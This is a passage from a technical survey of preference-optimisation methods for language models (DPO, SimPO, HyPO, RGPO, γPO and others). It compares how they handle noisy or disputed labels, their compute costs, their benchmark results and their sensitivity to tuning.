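RGPO also multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that rises with agreement among the annotators who expressed a preference, with more reliable annotators counting for more. In the example, the strong annotator's reliability of 0.8 balances the two weak ones at 0.4 each, so the pair gets the lowest possible weight. That weight is ½, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair when the scaling constant is 1, so a pair that divides annotators evenly still has considerable influence.

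#### The assumption of one true preference

These corrections require each pair to have one latent true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. The mathematics treats any departure from that preference as an error, although Huang and colleagues write that they regard the latent preference as a statistical summary of diverse opinions and do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer. If most annotators like detailed answers and a few consistently prefer short ones, the few will get confusion matrices that show low accuracy and will lose influence on every pair, including pairs where length is irrelevant.

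Simply combining the labels gave ties on 12% of pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while RGPO inferred ties on 29% and 32%, respectively, and discarded those pairs. Huang and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as ambiguous and noisy, though people may have firm but different preferences on some of them.

#### Results with natural disagreement

Huang and colleagues injected no noise and used labels from people throughout. They added RGPO to DPO and IPO, which have a reference model, and to SimPO, which does not. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval changed as follows:

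| | MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |

SimPO gained the most from RGPO, especially on HelpSteer2, where plain SimPO had performed very poorly. With Llama-3-8B, plain SimPO lowered the win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the starting point.

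HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels in the same list position as coming from one person. The six positions did differ in their scoring patterns, but the resulting reliabilities do not describe individuals. On MultiPref, which identifies its annotators, most of the people with very low reliability had labelled only a few pairs.

In an ablation with DPO on MultiPref, the estimated labels alone raised the rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, and the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. Dropping the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident gave 36.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from relabelling and discarding pairs, though the experiment does not separate these two effects.

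#### Judging users by a known difference between models

Ordinary users rarely judge the same pair of responses, so their labels can't be checked against each other. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user with attentiveness t should choose it with probability 0.5 + 0.2t. This is the random-flip model with flip rate ε, where t = 1 − 2ε. A user who chooses the stronger model 56% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.3, or a flip rate of 35%, and training can leave out that user's labels.

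The estimate needs many labels. After 50 comparisons, the user's share has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which makes the standard error of t about 0.35. The estimate also assumes that attentive users all favour the stronger model equally often, so a user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would look like one who guesses.

### Margins that adapt to each pair

SimPO already has a number that could vary with the quality of the label: its target margin. γPO, the method of *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, recomputes each pair's margin, mᵢ, during training by minimising

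−log σ(d − mᵢ) + τ × KL(margins ‖ uniform).

Lowering a margin always reduces the first term, and does so most for pairs with a small or negative d. The second term converts the margins in a batch to shares of their total and penalises unequal shares, with τ setting the strength of the penalty. As a result, pairs with a wide reward gap get larger margins and ambiguous pairs get smaller ones. The method doesn't require a flip rate or annotator identities, and it works with DPO as well as SimPO.

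γPO can change the updates only modestly. If the usual margin is 0.5 and γPO lowers it to 0.3 for a pair with d = 0, the update strength falls from 0.62 to 0.57. If γPO raises the margin to 0.7 for a pair with d = 3, the strength rises from 0.08 to 0.09. The update strength for the ambiguous pair is still about six times that for the clear one.

γPO's margin adjustment and label smoothing both weaken the update on an ambiguous pair, but they are not equivalent. A theorem in the γPO paper presents the adjustment as adaptive label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. The formula does not support this for pairs the policy ranks correctly, because ε has the same sign as the change in the margin, so lowering the margin makes ε negative. For example, with d = 1, lowering the margin from 0.5 to 0.4 gives an ε of about −0.03.

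To test γPO with noise, its developers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random and trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, so there was no reference model. The original labels came from a reward model. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

| Injected flips | 0% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 29.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| SimPO with γPO | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

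γPO's lead over plain SimPO is 1.9, 2.0 and 1.4 points. If it protected against flips, its lead should grow as the flips increase. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the lead did grow, from 2.2 to 3.2 points, but by less than the margin of error. The results suggest a small general improvement more than a specific defence against noise. The paper labels the smoothed version "rSimPO", after robust DPO, but the formula it prints is label smoothing, so the experiment does not test the unbiased correction on a reference-free loss.

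Label smoothing has no consistent effect on SimPO when the labels are unaltered. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.1% in the RE-PO experiments and lowered it from 54.3% to 53.0% in the γPO experiments.

### What theory guarantees without a correction

Ordinary losses can tolerate a surprising amount of random noise, because the flipped labels leave the majority label unchanged. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) work out when this holds with a limited number of labels. They study three methods that use a reference model, DPO, IPO and SLiC (which has a hinge loss), and measure the share of new, correctly labelled pairs that the trained model misranks.

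Their model of the data is simple. There are two possible one-token answers, and the internal vectors of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer. Training stops after a limited number of steps, before the model can fit every flipped label. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and there are enough labels, the error is at most a constant times

exp( −D κ² / (5(2 + κ)) ),

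where D is the dimension of the vectors and κ measures how concentrated each cluster is. With D = 512, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ for κ = 1 but 0.47 for κ = 1/8, which guarantees very little.

This bound does not depend on the flip rate ε, provided that ε stays below ½ by a margin that shrinks as the number of labels grows. For less concentrated data, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found for robust DPO. As ε approaches ½, the error rises almost linearly toward ½, the error rate of random guessing.

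Im and Li prove similar results for a second kind of noise, in which annotators choose the better response with probability σ(reward gap/ω). A larger ω makes every choice more random, but annotators still mislabel pairs with small reward gaps more often than pairs with large ones.

They tested the predictions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements about AI behaviour, with injected noise of both kinds. They avoided HH-RLHF because an estimated 25 to 30% of its labels are already noisy. The model's internal vectors for the two answers were 18.3 apart on statements about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 apart on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on the acausal-trade statements. The instruction-tuned version separated the two answers further on both sets and was more robust on both. Measuring this distance before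 training could therefore help show whether a dataset needs a noise correction.

The guarantee covers the ranking of labelled pairs, not the quality of generated text. It also does not apply to SimPO or CPO, because the proof covers only losses that measure the reward gap relative to a reference model.

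## What is gained and lost against DPO

Training without a reference model takes less memory and compute than DPO, and SimPO, the strongest of the common reference-free methods, also scores higher on most recent chat benchmarks. But SimPO changes more than the reference model, so its higher scores do not establish that the reference model made DPO perform worse. The reference model also limits how far the trained model drifts from it, which matters most when updates are large or labels are wrong.

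### Memory and training time

DPO computes the log-probability of each response twice, once with the policy and once with the reference model. The reference model needs only a forward pass, which computes the probabilities. The policy also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass on a pair of responses takes one unit of computation, DPO takes about four units per pair and a reference-free loss takes about three.

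Measured savings are close to that quarter. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, SimPO averaged 17.2 A100 GPU-hours over four models, 26% less than DPO's 23.2.

Dropping the reference model saves little memory because that model is never trained. A typical training setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter of the policy, counting the weights, the gradient and the optimiser's running averages, but only 2 bytes for each parameter of the frozen reference model.

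DPO can also avoid most of the extra memory use. The pairs are fixed and the reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities never change. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, describes a setting that computes them once and then discards the reference model. All the DPO loss needs from that model is the reference gap, one number per pair, or about 64,000 for the usual version of UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model separately.

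Precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities saves no time in a single pass over the data, because each pair still has to go through the reference model once. Over three passes, it cuts DPO's compute from 12 units per pair to 10, compared with 9 for a reference-free loss. It does not work for methods that update the reference model during training, such as Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO).

### When DPO eases off too early

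A stronger argument against the reference model is that DPO rewards the policy for improving on the reference model's gap between the two responses, even though the trained policy generates text without it. Yuan and colleagues show how this can weaken training on a pair that the policy still ranks wrongly.

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response the higher log-probability, with a gap (chosen minus rejected) of −3. Training has moved the policy's gap to −1, so the policy still favours the rejected response. The relative gap is −1 − (−3) = 2, and with β = 1 the strength of DPO's update is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. Without the reference gap, it would be σ(1) ≈ 0.73. DPO has nearly stopped correcting the pair because the policy is already much better on it than the reference model. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

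Such pairs are common. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative reference gap even with a reference model already trained with SimPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that a fine-tuned Mistral-7B gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

The size of the effect depends on β. With β = 0.01, which Yuan and colleagues used in their controlled comparison, gaps of −1 and −3 give update strengths of 0.495 with the reference model and 0.502 without it. To get 0.12 and 0.73, the gaps would have to be −100 and −300. Gaps that large can occur between responses of several hundred tokens, but often because one response is longer.

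So some negative gaps may not be errors. If a good answer has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, its total is −320, while a worse answer with 200 tokens averaging −1.0 has a total of −200. The gap is −120 even though the good answer's tokens are more predictable on average. A policy can write good long answers without giving this one a higher probability than every short one.

Ranking more preference pairs correctly does not guarantee better text. When Liu and colleagues lowered DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.005 on Mistral-7B, the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 60.5% to 70.4%, but its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval fell from 16.3% to 12.4%.

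### DPO, SimPO, CPO and KTO on chat benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The "base" models started from pretrained weights, followed by supervised fine-tuning, and the "instruct" models from the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. All the preference data came from UltraFeedback or its prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

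| | Reference model | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| KTO | yes | 12.9 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 40.5 |
| CPO | no | 13.1 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| SimPO | no | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |

On Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, the win rates were:

| | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct |
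|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.9 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 6.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| CPO | 6.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 30.0 |
| SimPO | 11.2 | 20.5 | 30.1 | 32.1 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight of these comparisons and in the four AlpacaEval win rates not corrected for length. CPO beat DPO in three of the twelve comparisons, and KTO beat DPO in one. All three of CPO's wins were on measures without a length correction, and Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

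CPO has no reference model either, so removing the reference model cannot by itself explain SimPO's lead. Length normalisation is a more plausible explanation. When Meng and colleagues removed it, SimPO's scores fell below DPO's on both the Mistral base model, where DPO scored 15.1%, and the instruct model, where DPO scored 26.8%.

SimPO's lead is less consistent in other settings. Yuan and colleagues also compared it with DPO using the HelpSteer2 dataset and two other models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with three measures for each. SimPO beat DPO on six of the nine measures. With Mistral-Nemo, it led by 1.7 points on the length-controlled win rate but trailed by 2.8 points on the uncorrected win rate and by 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The γPO experiments showed a similar split with Gemma-2-9B, where SimPO led by 3.1 points on the length-controlled win rate but trailed by 5.0 on Arena-Hard.

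Baselines also vary a lot between papers. With nominally the same Mistral base setup, DPO scored 15.1% in Meng and colleagues' paper and 22.6% in Yuan and colleagues'. That difference is larger than SimPO's lead in either paper, so only comparisons within a paper mean much.

Improved versions of DPO have also closed much of the gap with SimPO. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, TR-DPO had slightly higher length-controlled win rates than SimPO on both Llama models (31.8% and 46.7%), but lower ones on both Mistral models.

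DPO does slightly better than SimPO on tests of general ability. Yuan and colleagues ran six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics, and DPO had the higher average on three of the four models. The largest difference was on the Llama instruct model, where DPO averaged 63.3 and SimPO 61.4, just below the model's 61.6 before preference training. SimPO lowered that model's score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 77.3 to 72.5.

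### HyPO, a hybrid of the two

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), keeps the reference gap only when it is positive:

L_HyPO = −log σ( β × (policy gap − max(0, reference gap)) ).

If the reference model favours the chosen response, this is the DPO loss. Otherwise it is the loss with a uniform reference model. With β = 1, the update strengths are:

| Policy gap | Reference gap | DPO | Uniform reference | HyPO |
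|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

HyPO always makes the stronger of the DPO and reference-free updates. A positive reference gap therefore acts like a target margin that varies between pairs, and a negative gap no longer slows training.

With everything else held equal, HyPO raised the Llama base model's length-controlled win rate from DPO's 24.3% to 28.8%, and the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO raised the win rate only to 26.1% at the best weight. So correcting the negative reference gaps helps, although part of the gain may come from stronger updates in general.

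HyPO's headline results add two more changes. The reference model is a model of the same architecture that has already been trained with SimPO, and the loss subtracts a fixed margin of 10 from the log-likelihood gap. Removing each in turn gives these AlpacaEval win rates on Llama-3-8B:

| | Base, length-controlled | Base, uncorrected | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
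| HyPO | 34.7 | 33.6 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| Without the margin | 33.2 | 32.5 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 29.3 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 40.9 | 41.3 |

With an ordinary reference model, HyPO trails SimPO on the length-controlled win rate but leads on the uncorrected one. Its lead over SimPO on the length-controlled rate therefore depends on using a reference model trained with SimPO. HyPO takes no longer to train than DPO (7.1 hours against 7.2 in one test), but producing that reference model requires a complete SimPO run first.

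### Stability when the policy generates its own text

All these results come from offline training, where the responses and labels are fixed in advance. In online training, the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün derive the reference-free reward from the entropy bonus, and they tested whether this bonus can replace the KL penalty in online training.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not need PPO's value network. The two kinds of run differed only in the learning rate and the term added to the reward. The main risk in such training is over-optimisation, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

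With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the results depended on the model and the learning rate:

| | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | over-optimised | stable | – |
| 2.8B | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| 6.9B | over-optimised | stable | – |

The 2.8B model did not beat its SFT starting point with any of the six entropy coefficients tested. The 1B model improved at the lower learning rate, but it improved about as much with the coefficient set to zero, so the low learning rate, rather than the entropy bonus, had kept training stable.

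The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and so pulls it back, while the entropy bonus has no fixed point to pull the policy toward. Suppose the policy drifts into writing a strange 50-token summary with a log-probability of −50 under the policy and −150 under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 100 = 5 from the reward. The entropy bonus, which Çağatan and Akgün divide by length, adds 0.05 × 50/50 = 0.05.

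Two further tests support this explanation. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly did not stabilise the 2.8B model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it penalised entropy, stabilised the 1B model at 10⁻⁶ but not the 2.8B model.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, so it is unclear whether the 2.8B model is less stable than both the smaller and the larger one. The general failure at 10⁻⁶ is more convincing because it occurred at all three sizes.

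#### Why SimPO usually works offline

Çağatan and Akgün give two reasons why SimPO avoids this failure. First, SimPO trains on a fixed dataset of responses that a person or model has judged, so the policy cannot search for strange responses that a reward model overrates. Second, the target margin stands in for the reference gap, which stayed within a narrow range in their DPO run.

Their own offline experiment casts doubt on the second reason, because the learning rate determined whether training was stable. They trained the 1B model on TL;DR with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO. SimPO over-optimised with every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the over-optimisation worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it trained well, and a suitable margin then helped.

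Meng and colleagues likewise credit a small learning rate, along with varied data and the robustness of pretrained models, for keeping the model close to its starting point during SimPO training. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text.

A reference-free loss with no other safeguard does worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the uniform-reference loss alone, without CPO's fine-tuning term or SimPO's length normalisation. With both methods at their best settings, it scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval, against 16.3% for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long as DPO's. Its best β was 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. At that value, a log-likelihood gap of only 0.03 gives a modelled preference of 95%, so training stops widening the gap almost as soon as the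 policy ranks the pair correctly.

### The reference model as a second opinion on a label

DPO's reduction in training strength, which Yuan and colleagues criticise, is useful if the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator clicked the wrong button on the pair with a policy gap of −1 and a reference gap of −3. Both models favour the response the annotator meant to choose. DPO trains toward the mistaken label with a strength of 0.12, compared with 0.73 for the uniform-reference loss and HyPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify severe label noise when the reference model correctly favours the other response.

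At the first step, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so DPO gives every pair an update strength of ½. Without a reference model, a pair whose label contradicts the starting model by a gap of 3 gets 0.95, and one whose label agrees by the same gap gets 0.05. If the starting model ranks responses better than chance, mistaken labels are more common among the pairs that get stronger updates.

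How well a reference model protects against wrong labels depends on how often it favours the better response. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model favours the better response 80% of the time, independently of labelling errors. When the model and the label disagree, the label is wrong 31% of the time. If the model favours the better response only 55% of the time, that figure falls to 12%, barely above the 10% error rate across all labels. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model agreed with fewer than half of UltraFeedback's labels, so raw likelihood from an SFT model is poor evidence that a label is wrong.

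A reference model trained on the preference data could help more. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first trains a model on that data, then goes back to the SFT model and trains it with DPO, using the first model as the reference. Because the reference model differs from the policy at the start, the initial updates vary in strength between pairs. If the policy's gap is 5 and β is 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of 20 gets a strength of 0.82, and a pair with a reference gap of −10 gets 0.18. The method gives more weight to labels that fit the overall pattern and less to those that conflict with it. But the reference model learned from the same labels, so although this can reduce the effect of isolated mistakes, it will also give more weight to mistakes that many annotators share and less to consistent minority preferences.

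The starting model's probabilities can also help select data. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, kept only pairs whose two responses differed by at least a set amount in average log-probability per token under the reference model. Pairs with larger differences tended to have larger gaps between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, whichever response was more probable. Training DPO on the selected pairs raised MT-Bench scores by 0.14 to 0.40 points at the best threshold for each of three models. The largest gain came from training on 31% of the data, which gave a score of 7.80, compared with 7.40 for the full dataset.

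The filter is weaker than a check on the labels because it uses the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so it can find clear pairs but not mislabelled ones. But it needs the starting model only once, before training, so it could be combined with a reference-free loss, though Diwan and colleagues tested it only with DPO. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, separates methods poorly.

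### Tests with noisy labels and real disagreement

In the most direct comparison under noise, the FA-DPO experiment described earlier, DPO led SimPO by 8 points in ranking clean test pairs and by 17 points in win rate when 40% of the labels were flipped. A result at a single noise level does not show how much of that lead the flips caused. The flips also followed a pattern instead of being random.

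The γPO experiments tested only SimPO and its variants on randomly flipped labels, not DPO. With 20% of the labels flipped, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-7B was 24.5%, still above DPO's 22.5% on the original labels. DPO's score might have fallen less than SimPO's under the same noise, but it would have had to rise to overtake SimPO on this benchmark.

Other studies of noise leave out one side of the comparison. The baselines in *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) are DPO, IPO, label smoothing and robust DPO, which all use a reference model. Diverse Preference Learning was not compared with DPO. DRDO, which has no reference model, beat DPO in its developers' tests, but it relies on a separate reward model, and those tests did not include injected errors. No published experiment seems to compare DPO with several reference-free losses while raising the share of randomly flipped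 labels step by step.

There is even less evidence on real disagreement. Huang and colleagues' RGPO experiments used human labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and their uncorrected baselines allow a comparison of SimPO and DPO. On MultiPref, SimPO beat DPO by more than 20 points for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On HelpSteer2, the two methods were level for Llama-3-8B, but DPO led by 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan and colleagues also trained on HelpSteer2 and found SimPO ahead of DPO on all three measures. The results conflict even on the same dataset, and the final judge in every case was a language model with one set of preferences. No test seems to have varied the amount of persistent disagreement and then checked which people each trained model serves.

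Neither loss can by itself identify a wrong label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that methods such as SimPO typically keep the recorded direction of each pair, so they do not directly handle labels that training should reverse or treat as having no direction. The basic DPO loss has the same limitation, because the reference model only changes how strongly training pushes toward the recorded winner.

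### Sensitivity to tuning

DPO's results depend heavily on β. Liu and colleagues trained two SFT models with five values and measured their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval:

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

The best β for Mistral makes Tulu worse than it was before training. A poor choice of β can also reverse a comparison between methods. An earlier DPO model trained from the same Mistral model with β = 0.1 scored 13.4%, below the 14.7% of a comparable ORPO model. But DPO with β = 0.01 beat both.

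Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to individual tokens. As β fell, DPO drastically changed the probabilities of a small set of tokens, sometimes by a factor of more than 20,000. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, which explains why a low β tended to produce longer answers. DPO's implicit penalty applies to whole responses and does not stop such changes to single tokens.

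*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO across ranges of settings. Their best runs scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. DPO's score dropped sharply from its best run to its 75th-percentile run, while the other two dropped less. This gives SimPO a practical advantage for someone who can do only a few training runs. But length-normalised DPO has the same advantage and still uses a reference model, which again suggests that length normalisation is the cause.

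SimPO needs a margin as well as β, and in Çağatan and Akgün's offline test it failed at a learning rate that worked for DPO. In the *Practical Analysis* experiments, it also moved further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO did.

### Choosing the reference model

DPO also requires a decision that reference-free methods avoid, namely which model to use as the reference. The default is the SFT model, but Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones. These are the best AlpacaEval scores across values of β:

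| Model being trained | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did better with a stronger reference model from its own family and worse with one from another family, counting Tulu 2 as a Llama model because it is built on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar, but this rule is tentative because it rests on only four combinations. The best β also rose to 1 with a suitable strong reference, so changing the reference model means tuning β again.

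Using several reference models at once does not seem to help. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) tested four ways of weighting them, and ordinary DPO with almost any single reference model beat nearly all of them. The paper suggests that the reference model mainly checks that text is grammatical and regular, while the policy learns mostly from the preference data.

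Another experiment by Liu and colleagues partly supports that view. They replaced the reference model's probability for each response with the probability it gave the same text without the prompt, which can reflect how fluent the text is but not whether it answers the prompt. The trained model's responses were only 8% longer than DPO's, so even this reference prevented most of the excess length seen without one. The trained model scored 13.6%, compared with 12.8% with no reference and 16.3% with the usual one, which suggests that conditioning the reference on the prompt also matters.
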